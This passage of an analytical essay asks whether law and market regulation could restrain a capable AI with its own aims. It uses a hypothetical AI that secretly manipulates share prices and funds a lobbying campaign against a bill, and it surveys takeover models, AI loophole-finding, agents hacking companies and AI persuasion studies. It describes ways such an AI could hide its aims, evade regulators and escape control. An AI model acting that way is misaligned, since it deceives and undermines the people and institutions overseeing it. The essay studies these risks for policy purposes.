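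One of his readers raised an objection that comes closer to the bill case. Oxygen corrodes metal, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the atmosphere, with a subsidy for everyone now alive who needs to breathe, and the reader asks on what basis 10 billion people could object. The reader adds that hyperinflation could wipe out human savings. In both cases the AIs could respect every existing property right. Law protects people much less against an AI that influences the rules, which is all the AI in the bill case aims to do, than against one that breaks them.

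### A game in which both sides attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that peace between people and AIs would arise under present law. They ask which legal changes would make peace the better choice for both. The AI in their model has goals that differ from ours, reasons strategically and is moderately powerful. It has some chance of escaping human control but risks losing if it tries.

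The model is a game with two players, one standing for all people and the other for all AIs. Each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that could permanently stop people from pursuing their goals. Each cell of the table lists the AI's payoff first and people's payoff second.

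| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects the assumptions that attacks destroy value, that a successful attacker takes most of what is left, and that striking is better than having to defend.

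Current law encourages people to attack an AI by switching it off. An AI is its owner's property, and Salib and Goldstein note that a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. The owner benefits from switching off the old system, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone who might help, including the police and the government.

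An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In the model, such a right might raise the AI's payoff to 1,500 when it obeys people who exploit it, and lower people's payoff to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking, and people still prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work, because people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to suspect that people would later withdraw a right that required them to give up a lot.

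Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to fight would be useless, since after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can make as many as they want, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

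This calculation gives future deals the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only raise the number of deals required, but that is true only if the players are patient enough. If each deal has a probability d of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At one deal a day, that allows about a 20% chance of the trade ending within a year. An AI that expects its maker to replace it next spring could therefore expect to gain more from attacking than from trading. The right to sue would have to protect the AI from replacement too, and I think the power to replace an AI is the last thing AI companies would willingly give up.

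Even with patient players, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, as does trade. Each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also help here, by signalling that people intend to trade.

People would also need something to sell to an AI. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the power supply and leave people without power.

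In the bill case, these rights could give the AI lawful savings to lose and less reason to hide, but also its own money to spend on policy institutes. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights. They note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without having free speech rights for what they do abroad. A ban on political spending by AIs would fit their scheme, but enforcing it would require tracing the money through the consultancy.

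### The city run by mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that law would protect us. They ask the reader to imagine a city whose laws give ordinary mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice decide by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone can predict the mice won't stay in charge, even though nobody can predict the date of the revolution or the form of the next government.

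Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the argument about unravelling contracts. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief among other farmers. AIs could similarly respect one another's property and ignore ours without inconsistency. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds before making a deal, or jointly build another AI that both trust. People could do neither, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. In the example with ten AIs, robbing humans would therefore add almost no risk. Yudkowsky and Soares also think there may be only one dominant AI, which would have no society of AIs whose rules it had to respect.

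Defenders of law can reply that people, unlike the mice, can sign contracts, give evidence and repair servers, and would start out in control of the courts, banks and power stations. The prediction also has no date, so a legal order that is bound to fail eventually could still last for decades if the AIs are only somewhat better than human experts. People could use that time to change what AI systems can do or own. The idea that AIs will be able to inspect each other's minds is also a guess about future technology, and without that ability they would have the same trouble trusting each other as everyone else.

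These replies work best for the AIs Salib and Goldstein consider, and they explicitly exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Such systems might need nothing from us, though Salib and Goldstein think even some superintelligent AIs could still gain from trade. So the two pairs of writers disagree partly about how much more capable than people the AI is. If people can't follow what it does at all, the city of mice seems to me the better comparison.

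The residents of that city could get their way without a revolution by putting cheese on the option they preferred. The mice would still own the city and make all the decisions, and a human court could find nothing wrong with the procedure.

### Obedience to the letter

An AI could also obey the rules as written while defeating their purpose. The security expert Bruce Schneier described this possibility in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He calls any clever, unintended exploitation of a system's rules a "hack", whether the system is a computer, a tax code or a set of financial regulations. His examples include the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a legal arrangement in which American technology firms avoided tax by passing profits through two Irish companies and a Dutch one. Ireland did not close it completely until 2020.

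Finance has many such cases. From 1933 American law banned banks from paying interest on current accounts. In 1972 a savings bank in Massachusetts began offering a savings account from which customers could pay others with a "negotiable order of withdrawal", which was much like a cheque. Regulators could have tried to ban these accounts everywhere, but in 1980 Congress allowed them across the country, which shows how a popular loophole can become law.

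Schneier expects AI to find loopholes faster and in greater numbers than human tax advisers do, and it might find them without looking for them. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating when they programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Schneier points out that an AI told to design an engine that performs well and passes the tests might arrive at the same trick, and that its makers might not notice. He adds that a legislature could have an AI search a draft law for loopholes before passing it. This would help with new laws sooner than with the many already in force.

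The AI in the bill case would find many gaps in the law to use. The main American lobbying law, for instance, requires people to register if clients pay them to contact legislators, but it doesn't cover persuading voters to contact legislators.

### Building AI to follow the law

If an AI has no reason of its own to obey the law, its makers could try to build obedience in. In *Law-Following AI 1*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe defined a "law-following AI" as one designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human rules, as if they applied to it as they do to people. It would comply whether or not the person it works for wanted it to. When a reader objected that nobody could make an AI follow every law, O'Keefe replied that he meant only a defined set.

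In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed this into a proposal for AI agents that are as competent as human experts and could otherwise do many things that would be illegal for a person. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that before governments trust agents with public powers, they should check that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. An official can refuse an illegal order, and under the proposal, software that replaces the official would be expected to do the same.

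The proposal would place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status with existing ones, including that of entities in Spain that have no legal personality. In Spain, for example, an estate that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax. So an entity can have a legal duty without being a legal person, though in the Spanish case people connected to the estate can pay.

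O'Keefe's definition improves on obedience to the letter of the law because it requires the AI to interpret rules as lawyers do, which often includes asking what a rule is for. An AI that followed it would have to give up most of the dishonest version of the campaign against the bill, but it could still run the honest version, which breaks few rules under any reading. Someone would also have to verify that the AI follows the law when nobody is watching, which is about as hard as verifying that it has no hidden aims. The idea is still at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call such systems only "plausibly desirable".

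### Intent, and the people behind an agent

If the AI has no reason to obey the law and nobody has built one in, the law has to work through people, as it does with dangerous machinery. The incidents of 2026 gave American lawyers their first serious cases of this kind, although these concerned hacking rather than influence.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), former Justice Department official Kiran Raj sees no indication that OpenAI or the other companies told their agents to enter anyone's network. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he expects prosecutors to have trouble attributing that intention to the company.

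Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, gave a very different account at a conference in Austin on 25 September 2026. CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that he said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". Ferguson said companies had claimed to have lost control of their agents, but audit trails then showed that the agents had done what they were told. He thinks existing law can deal with this. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes him comparing agents to ordinary tools: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

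Raj and Ferguson may be describing the same facts. OpenAI instructed its models to attempt difficult hacking tasks, with some safeguards off, but as far as anyone has shown, it didn't instruct them to attack Hugging Face. Whether the agents "did what they were told" depends on whether an instruction to reach a goal covers every means of reaching it. Ferguson's comparison to a hammer leaves out what makes these cases hard, which is that the AI chooses the means. The comparison is even weaker in the case of the bill, because nobody at the company gave the AI any instruction about it.

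Prosecutors can avoid part of the need to prove intent. Mondaq notes that one part of the hacking law covers reckless damage, and that it might apply to a company that switches off safeguards while leaving a system connected to outside networks. The law also lets victims sue. However, the recklessness provision applies only to the damage, and somebody must still have intentionally entered the computer without permission, so the problem Raj describes remains.

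Civil liability depends less on states of mind. In the same Associated Press article, republished by the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested that an AI company might resemble a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. In many places, the keeper of a wild animal usually has to pay for the harm it does even if the cage was properly locked. For AI, however, a claimant may have to show that the company was careless, which is difficult if nobody knows what careful testing of such a system involves.

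The claimant must also pick a defendant. In the bill case, one company probably built the model and another used it for investment research. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a large provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms decide whether the provider or the customer bears the loss. They don't normally stop an outsider from suing the provider, but they give the two companies a reason to spend years blaming each other.

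The White House wants to rely largely on liability rather than new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, relays Bloomberg's report that legal experts doubt whether existing law is adequate for this. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, pointed out that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A possible example is the fake tip that Anthropic's models sent the police during testing, since a person who knowingly did that would usually be committing an offence. Members of Congress have drafted bills to narrow this gap, including one that would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

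Making developers pay damages would still not help much with the honest campaign against the bill. Courts award damages for losses that the law recognises, and voters suffer no such loss when a bill lapses, so there may be nobody with the right to sue.

### Companies with no human members

So far there has always been a company to sue. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software might come to control a company with no human members. The founder of a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose members can write most of its internal rules, states in its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then gives the company some money and resigns as its only member. Many state laws would dissolve an LLC that has no members for long, but Bayern argued that the agreement might be able to override this. If not,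 two LLCs could serve as each other's only member. The program would not become a legal person, but it would control a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, took up the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and concluded that governments would struggle to prevent it. States and countries compete for the fees that companies pay to register, so a founder turned away by one could go to another. He thought such companies would be especially useful for crime, since there is nobody in them to imprison. The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would read the statutes as Bayern does. Judges tend to resist readings that lead to absurd results, but they can reject the arrangement only after somebody brings it to court.

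Some company laws already require human directors. Every British company must have at least one, and Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Delaware's rules for LLCs contain no such requirement.

Rules on disclosing owners could also reveal that nobody is behind a company, but they vary widely. A 2021 US law required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there with a duty to report. Britain has had a public register of the people who control companies since 2016, and in November 2025 it began requiring those people to verify their identity. A British company that has no such person can simply say so on the register. The European Union's highest court ended the general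 public's access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, though authorities can still use them.

An AI might not need a company. Veitch discusses agents that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers, and control their own cryptocurrency. No bank holds their funds, so a judge could not order one to freeze them. He thinks states will lose power over such agents as the agents become more self-sufficient. That may be true when programs deal with each other, but the economists at the policy institute need ordinary money to pay their rent. At some point the cryptocurrency must be converted, usually at an exchange that could lose its licence if it defied a court.

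Courts can also act without finding anyone to blame. They can order a company to stop using a system, or dissolve the company. American prosecutors can sue property itself, as in the 2006 case *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*. But to keep the money, they must connect it to an offence, and if the offence requires intent and no human had any, there may be no offence to connect it to. An order to stop using a system likewise requires some rule that the system is breaking.

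A legislature could ban AI accounts that have no named human owner, regardless of anyone's intent. The AI could respond by paying someone a few hundred dollars to be named as the owner. People already sell this service to companies that want to hide their owners. The service would cost much more if the named owner were liable for everything the AI did.

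## Whether market regulators could find and stop an AI that trades and manipulates

An AI's trades in financial markets would be easier to trace than most other things it might do, because every order comes from an account and a broker has checked who opened it. The AI in the bill case earns money by trading, which is legal. It also sells technology shares on committee days to make investors look nervous. This may be market manipulation, which means trading or spreading information to give a false picture of price, supply or demand. The AI spends part of its profit on a policy institute, and that spending is mostly outside a market regulator's remit.

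### How fast a trading fortune could grow

Anyone who buys a lot of a share pushes its price up while still buying. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the usual formula for the size of this effect:

I = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here I is the average price change, σ is the share's daily volatility (roughly, how far its price moves on a typical day), Q is the size of the order, V is the amount traded in a day, and Y is a constant near 1. If the price typically moves 2% a day and the order equals 10% of a day's trading, the order moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

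*Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) attributes the square-root relation between order size and price impact to a shortage of orders near the current price. If the number of orders waiting at each price rises in proportion to its distance from the current price, a buyer has to use up four times as many orders to push the price twice as far.

The rule has held up well. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested it in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* with eight years of records covering every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across all actively traded shares, they measured an exponent of 0.489, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. Their average constant was 0.84, which would make the price change in the example 0.53%. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar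 (2026) found a constant of 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. Those values would make the price change 0.44% or 0.22%. The formula therefore predicts how impact grows with order size better than it predicts an exact price.

It also limits what a trader can earn from being right. Suppose the AI knows a share is 0.5% too cheap, its price typically moves 2% a day, and $1 billion of it changes hands daily. The AI profits most by buying until its purchases have closed the gap. With Y at 1, that takes (0.5 ÷ 2)² = 1/16 of a day's trading, or $62.5 million. The average price it pays is two thirds of the way from the starting price to the correct one, so it keeps a third of the 0.5%, or about $104,000, if it can later sell at the correct price without pushing it down. To make $1 billion in a year, it would have to repeat this about 9,600 times, or in nearly 40 companies' shares every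 trading day.

Nobody is known to find errors that large so reliably. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund probably has the best long-term trading record, at about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Its managers have kept it to roughly $10 billion by paying out the profits, because its methods earn lower returns on larger sums. A superhuman AI might find many more mispriced shares than Renaissance does, but its returns on each one would also fall as it invested more.

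Splitting the orders among many accounts doesn't remove the limit. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root rule applies to the combined order of traders who buy or sell together, though it holds well only when that order is between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Extra accounts do hide the size of the order from anyone who looks at one account at a time. Trading in many countries and kinds of asset helps more, because each market has its own volume. The rule doesn't apply to private deals, such as buying a start-up or licensing a patent, and an AI that could design products might get rich faster by running a business than by trading.

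Moving a large company's price on purpose is expensive for the same reason. If $20 billion of the company's shares trade each day and their volatility is 2%, the AI would have to sell $2 billion to push the price down by 0.6%. It would then lose about $4 million buying the shares back, or more if the price had already recovered. A fall that small would not make the news. A small company is a much easier target. If only $5 million of its shares trade each day and their volatility is 4%, selling $500,000 would move the price by about 1.3%.

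### What the records can reveal

In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database records every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and options. Tokyo's similarly complete records follow each order from start to finish and identify the server it came from. Sato and Kanazawa could group those servers into trading desks. A regulator with such data can reconstruct almost any period of trading.

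Brokers add human judgment, because software typically flags a suspicious pattern, such as an account that keeps placing large orders and cancelling them, and compliance staff decide whether to report it. Brokers in Britain and the European Union must report orders and trades that look like market abuse, and American brokers must file suspicious-activity reports with the Treasury. Brokers must also verify who their customers are. When an investment firm reports a trade under EU rules, it must identify the person or algorithm that made the decision.

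In the bill case, all of this would work as intended and still reveal little. The account belongs to a real company that passes every identity check, and the sales are real. An analyst would have to think of comparing the sales with the parliamentary calendar. Suppose the bill clears six committees, and the AI sells heavily on all six days but on only a quarter of other days. The chance of this happening by luck is 0.25⁶, or about 1 in 4,100. Among 10,000 funds, however, two or three would show the same pattern by luck. Many others would sell on those days legitimately, because the bill is bad for technology companies.

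### Why the same trade can be legal or illegal

A large sale that pushes a price down might be fraud, or it might come from a pension fund that needs cash. American law distinguishes the two mainly by the trader's intent. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) explains that manipulation has two main elements, intent and a manipulative act, and that both may be hard to prove against an AI. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so only intent distinguishes them from spoofers.

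The AI's sales of technology shares would be an even harder case, because it actually sells the shares and bears the risk. American courts disagree about whether real trades on an open market can be manipulation purely because of the trader's purpose. Even a court that accepted that they can would need to find that a person had that purpose, and nobody at the company does.

Rauterberg and his colleagues tested whether software could learn to manipulate a market by itself. They built a simulated stock market and trained an algorithm only to maximise profit. The algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the market's average price that day, weighted by trade volume. It learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average, because it gained more on the contract than it lost on the trades. In a hypothetical case where the contract covers $400 million of shares, losing $1 million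 on trades to move the average by 0.5% would gain $2 million on the contract. Two different training methods each produced this behaviour.

The manipulator lost money to the other traders in the simulation, so they had no reason to complain unless they held a similar contract. The losers were outsiders whose contracts used the same average, and they might never look at the trades that set it.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation does not require intent, although the EU's criminal offence does. The regulation covers trades that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. A European regulator could therefore act against the algorithm in Rauterberg's simulation more easily than an American one could. The sales in the bill case would be difficult to act against under either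 law, because it is hard to call them a false signal when other investors are selling for the same reason.

### The Flash Crash and its two explanations

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Indices were already down over 4% that afternoon when they fell a further 5 to 6% in minutes, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by over 60% from those moments earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

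The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published their joint explanation on 30 September. Their central finding, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), was that at 2:32 p.m. a large investor, widely identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. These are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and TraderPlanet puts the value of the 75,000 contracts at about $4.1 billion. The investor's program sold at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

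That instruction made the program sell faster the more others traded. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts. They then "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45 the futures exchange's own safety system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

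The square-root rule suggests that the sale alone can't explain the crash. The sale made up about 1.3% of that day's trading in the contract. At a daily volatility of 2%, the rule predicts a fall of 2% × √0.013, or about 0.2%. Even if volatility was four times as high that afternoon, the predicted fall is under 1%. The rule describes averages, and the program carried out its order in only about 20 minutes, but most of the fall must have come from how other traders and their programs reacted.

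On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the authorities announced a second explanation. British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept them at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, so other traders could see them but would rarely fill them. On the day of the crash it ran for over two hours and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. The CFTC claimed only that this contributed to the conditions for the crash. According to the Wall Street Journal's *‘Flash Crash’ Charges Filed* (2015), Sarao made $879,000 that day, out of more than $40 million in about five years.

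In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. He had been helping prosecutors understand other spoofers.

Regulators were discouragingly slow to catch Navinder Sarao. They spent months studying the trading during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, but their report didn't mention spoofing as a cause, and Sarao wasn't arrested until April 2015. He was one man using modified commercial software. By the CFTC's account, he used his program on over 400 trading days and was still manipulating prices two weeks before his arrest. A superhuman AI would presumably vary its pattern more than he did.

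But an outsider caught Sarao by studying data. Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented the whistleblower and so has an interest in the story, says its client spent hundreds of hours on his analysis before taking it to the CFTC. An AI without human accomplices has no insider to inform on it, but a stranger could still analyse its orders. Detecting the manipulation and tracing it to Sarao took nearly all of the five years. Once officials knew whom to look for, they moved quickly. A judge froze his assets on the day the CFTC filed its case in secret, four days before his arrest.

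### The explosion that never happened

On the morning of 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with the claim that there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. One of the accounts that posted it had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link with the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% at most and recovered within minutes. The Pentagon's police and the Arlington County fire department jointly announced that there had been no explosion. Prices seem to have started recovering before the announcement, as people noticed that nobody at the scene was reporting anything.

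The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* puts the losses at $500 billion, a figure others have repeated, but that is too large for a 0.3% fall. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $35 trillion at the time, so a 0.3% fall was about $105 billion, and a $500 billion loss would have required a fall of 1.4%. Also, only people who sold during those few minutes lost anything.

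Even the smaller figure would be expensive to produce by trading. If an index has a daily volatility of 1%, pushing it down 0.3% would take sales equal to 9% of a day's volume. Spreading false news costs almost nothing by comparison, and whoever spreads it can bet on the fall beforehand.

The picture was easy to disprove because firefighters could look at the building. An AI that wanted a longer-lasting effect could choose something harder to check, such as a forged memo about a company's debts. The company would deny it, but companies also deny true stories, so investors might need days to learn whether the memo was real. Such a forgery is illegal in every major market, so the AI would be relying on nobody tracing the memo back to it. Investigators would probably start with whoever had bet against the company's shares just before the memo appeared.

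### Algorithms that learn to collude

Existing law at least describes manipulation by a single trader. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a harder case, in which several programs together distort a market without any agreement among them.

In one simulated market, two trading programs receive the true value of an asset that lasts for one round. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a dealer sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. If both programs trade heavily on their information, the price moves close to the true value and their profits shrink. Each earns more if both trade lightly, but either could earn still more by trading heavily while the other trades lightly, so this arrangement should be unstable.

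The programs know nothing about each other or about how the market works. Each keeps a table that scores every possible order in every situation, and a situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the present true value. After each round the program updates one score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best score available next round)

The programs mostly tried orders at random early on, and later mostly picked the order with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times, stopping each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

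When there was little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (ordinary competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. They had learned something like a threat of retaliation. When the researchers forced one program to trade heavily for a single round, it profited at the other's expense. In the next round both traded heavily and earned less than usual, and then they gradually returned to trading less. When the researchers hid the last price, neither program could tell what the other had done, and the extra profit disappeared.

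With a lot of random trading, the threat no longer worked, but the programs still earned more than under competition because both learned to trade too cautiously. If a heavy trade is unlucky, it loses a lot of money, so the program gives heavy trading a low score and stops trying it. If the trade is lucky, the program keeps trading heavily until further results correct the score. Both programs therefore end up underrating heavy trading, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

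Cases under American competition law mainly depend on evidence of an agreement, such as messages or meetings, and these programs leave none. In the Bloomberg Law article *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so behaviour without agreement or intent can't be collusion. He may be right about the word, but investors on the other side of the trades get worse prices either way, and the lack of agreement or intent would make it difficult for a regulator to bring a case.

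It is much less certain that the result carries over to real markets. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. The paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou's website. In an earlier version, Dou and colleagues accept that a better algorithm could break up the second kind of collusion, but they call this improbable because rivals would copy it until nobody made much profit. That prospect might deter firms that expect to compete with each other for years. But a newcomer with a much better algorithm could take the profits before rivals copied it, and a superhuman AI would be such a newcomer.

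The simulations also suggest that AI systems might not distrust one another as members of a human cartel do. An offer of leniency can't turn these programs against one another, because they have nothing to confess. If very simple programs can learn to hold back together without communicating, more capable ones from different companies might too.

### What reformers propose

Rauterberg favours changing the test of intent. In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the FAIRR Act, which would have made people responsible for breaches of securities law by an AI they deploy unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. As Rauterberg notes, this amounts to asking whether they were careless. The bill lapsed with that Congress in January 2025. He also wants regulators to rely less on punishing individuals and more on rules set in advance for exchanges and brokers, with milder penalties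 and less attention to motives.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, would also regulate through banks, brokers and fund managers. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, he warns of dangers that are "too fast to stop" and "too opaque to understand". He would raise penalties for firms that handle AI badly and, according to The Regulatory Review, go easier on those with good controls. Regulators would also run stress tests to see how firms react to false data made by AI. He thinks ordinary investors should buy and hold, since people who rarely trade are hard to trick into a bad trade.

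Regulators have been more cautious. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets. The report described how firms use AI and listed risks including malicious use, faulty models and data, and dependence on a few suppliers, but IOSCO left recommendations for later. In guidance from 2021, IOSCO had asked firms to make a senior manager responsible for the AI they use and to keep testing it after deployment.

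Warner's test would help most in the bill case, because it would give the company a reason to ask why its system sells on committee days, and the company is better placed than any regulator to find out. But courts can only require reasonable steps, so if the AI hides its aims too well for a normal audit to uncover them, the company could run the audit, find nothing and avoid liability. The test also applies only where the AI has broken securities law, and most of this AI's market activity is legal.

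### Rival traders and trading halts

Competition among traders limits manipulation without anyone having to prove guilt. A trader who pushes a price away from its true value gives everyone else a chance to profit by pushing it back. Thousands of firms look for such chances, many of them using AI, and they would soon trade ahead of an AI that followed a regular pattern. On this view, the best defence against a superhuman trader is a large number of competitors that are nearly as capable, and the quick recovery after the Pentagon picture supports it.

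Rival traders can correct a manipulated price when they recognise that it is wrong and have a reason to correct it. In Rauterberg's simulation they had no such reason, because they gained what the manipulator lost. In the Flash Crash, fast traders made the fall worse for several minutes. In Dou and colleagues' market, the programs that should have competed profits away learned to share them. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, points to conditions that regulators could influence: collusion is easier when a few firms hold most of the technology and data, and when their algorithms are alike.

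Trading halts work faster than any investigation because an exchange can stop trading without knowing who caused a fall. Benzinga's *SEC Report* records that no market-wide halt was triggered during the Flash Crash because prices hadn't fallen far enough. Regulators have since lowered the thresholds. American exchanges now stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., which happened four times in March 2020. They also pause trading in a single large company's shares for five minutes if the price stays about 5% away from its recent average for more than 15 seconds.

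These limits would contain an AI that traded recklessly or hastily, but not one patient enough to stay below them. An order of 10% of a day's volume moves the price of a typical share by 0.6%, and the AI could place such orders for years without triggering a halt. It would earn less than by taking risks, but still enough to fund a policy institute.

Once the money leaves the brokerage account, the market regulator mostly can't track it. The bank that transfers it checks for signs of crime, such as a false name or funds from an illegal source. Here the customer is a real company, the profits come from legal trades, and the payment goes to a consultancy that has sent an invoice.

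## How far an AI can change public opinion

In the bill case, the AI spends months talking with voters before the party leaders look at their polling and let the bill lapse. Researchers have begun to test whether such conversations could change poll results. They measure how much a conversation changes people's stated attitudes, how long the change lasts, and whether people then act differently. To measure attitudes, they usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and compare them with a control group. If average agreement ends at 62 among people who talked with a persuader and at 51 in the control group, the effect is 11 points.

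### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models from four companies with unusually skilled human persuaders. Paid participants typically spent 14 minutes exchanging text messages about one of ten British policy proposals with either an AI or a human persuader, and weren't told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

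The AI beat every group of human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
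|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. When the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

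In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for one with a canvasser.

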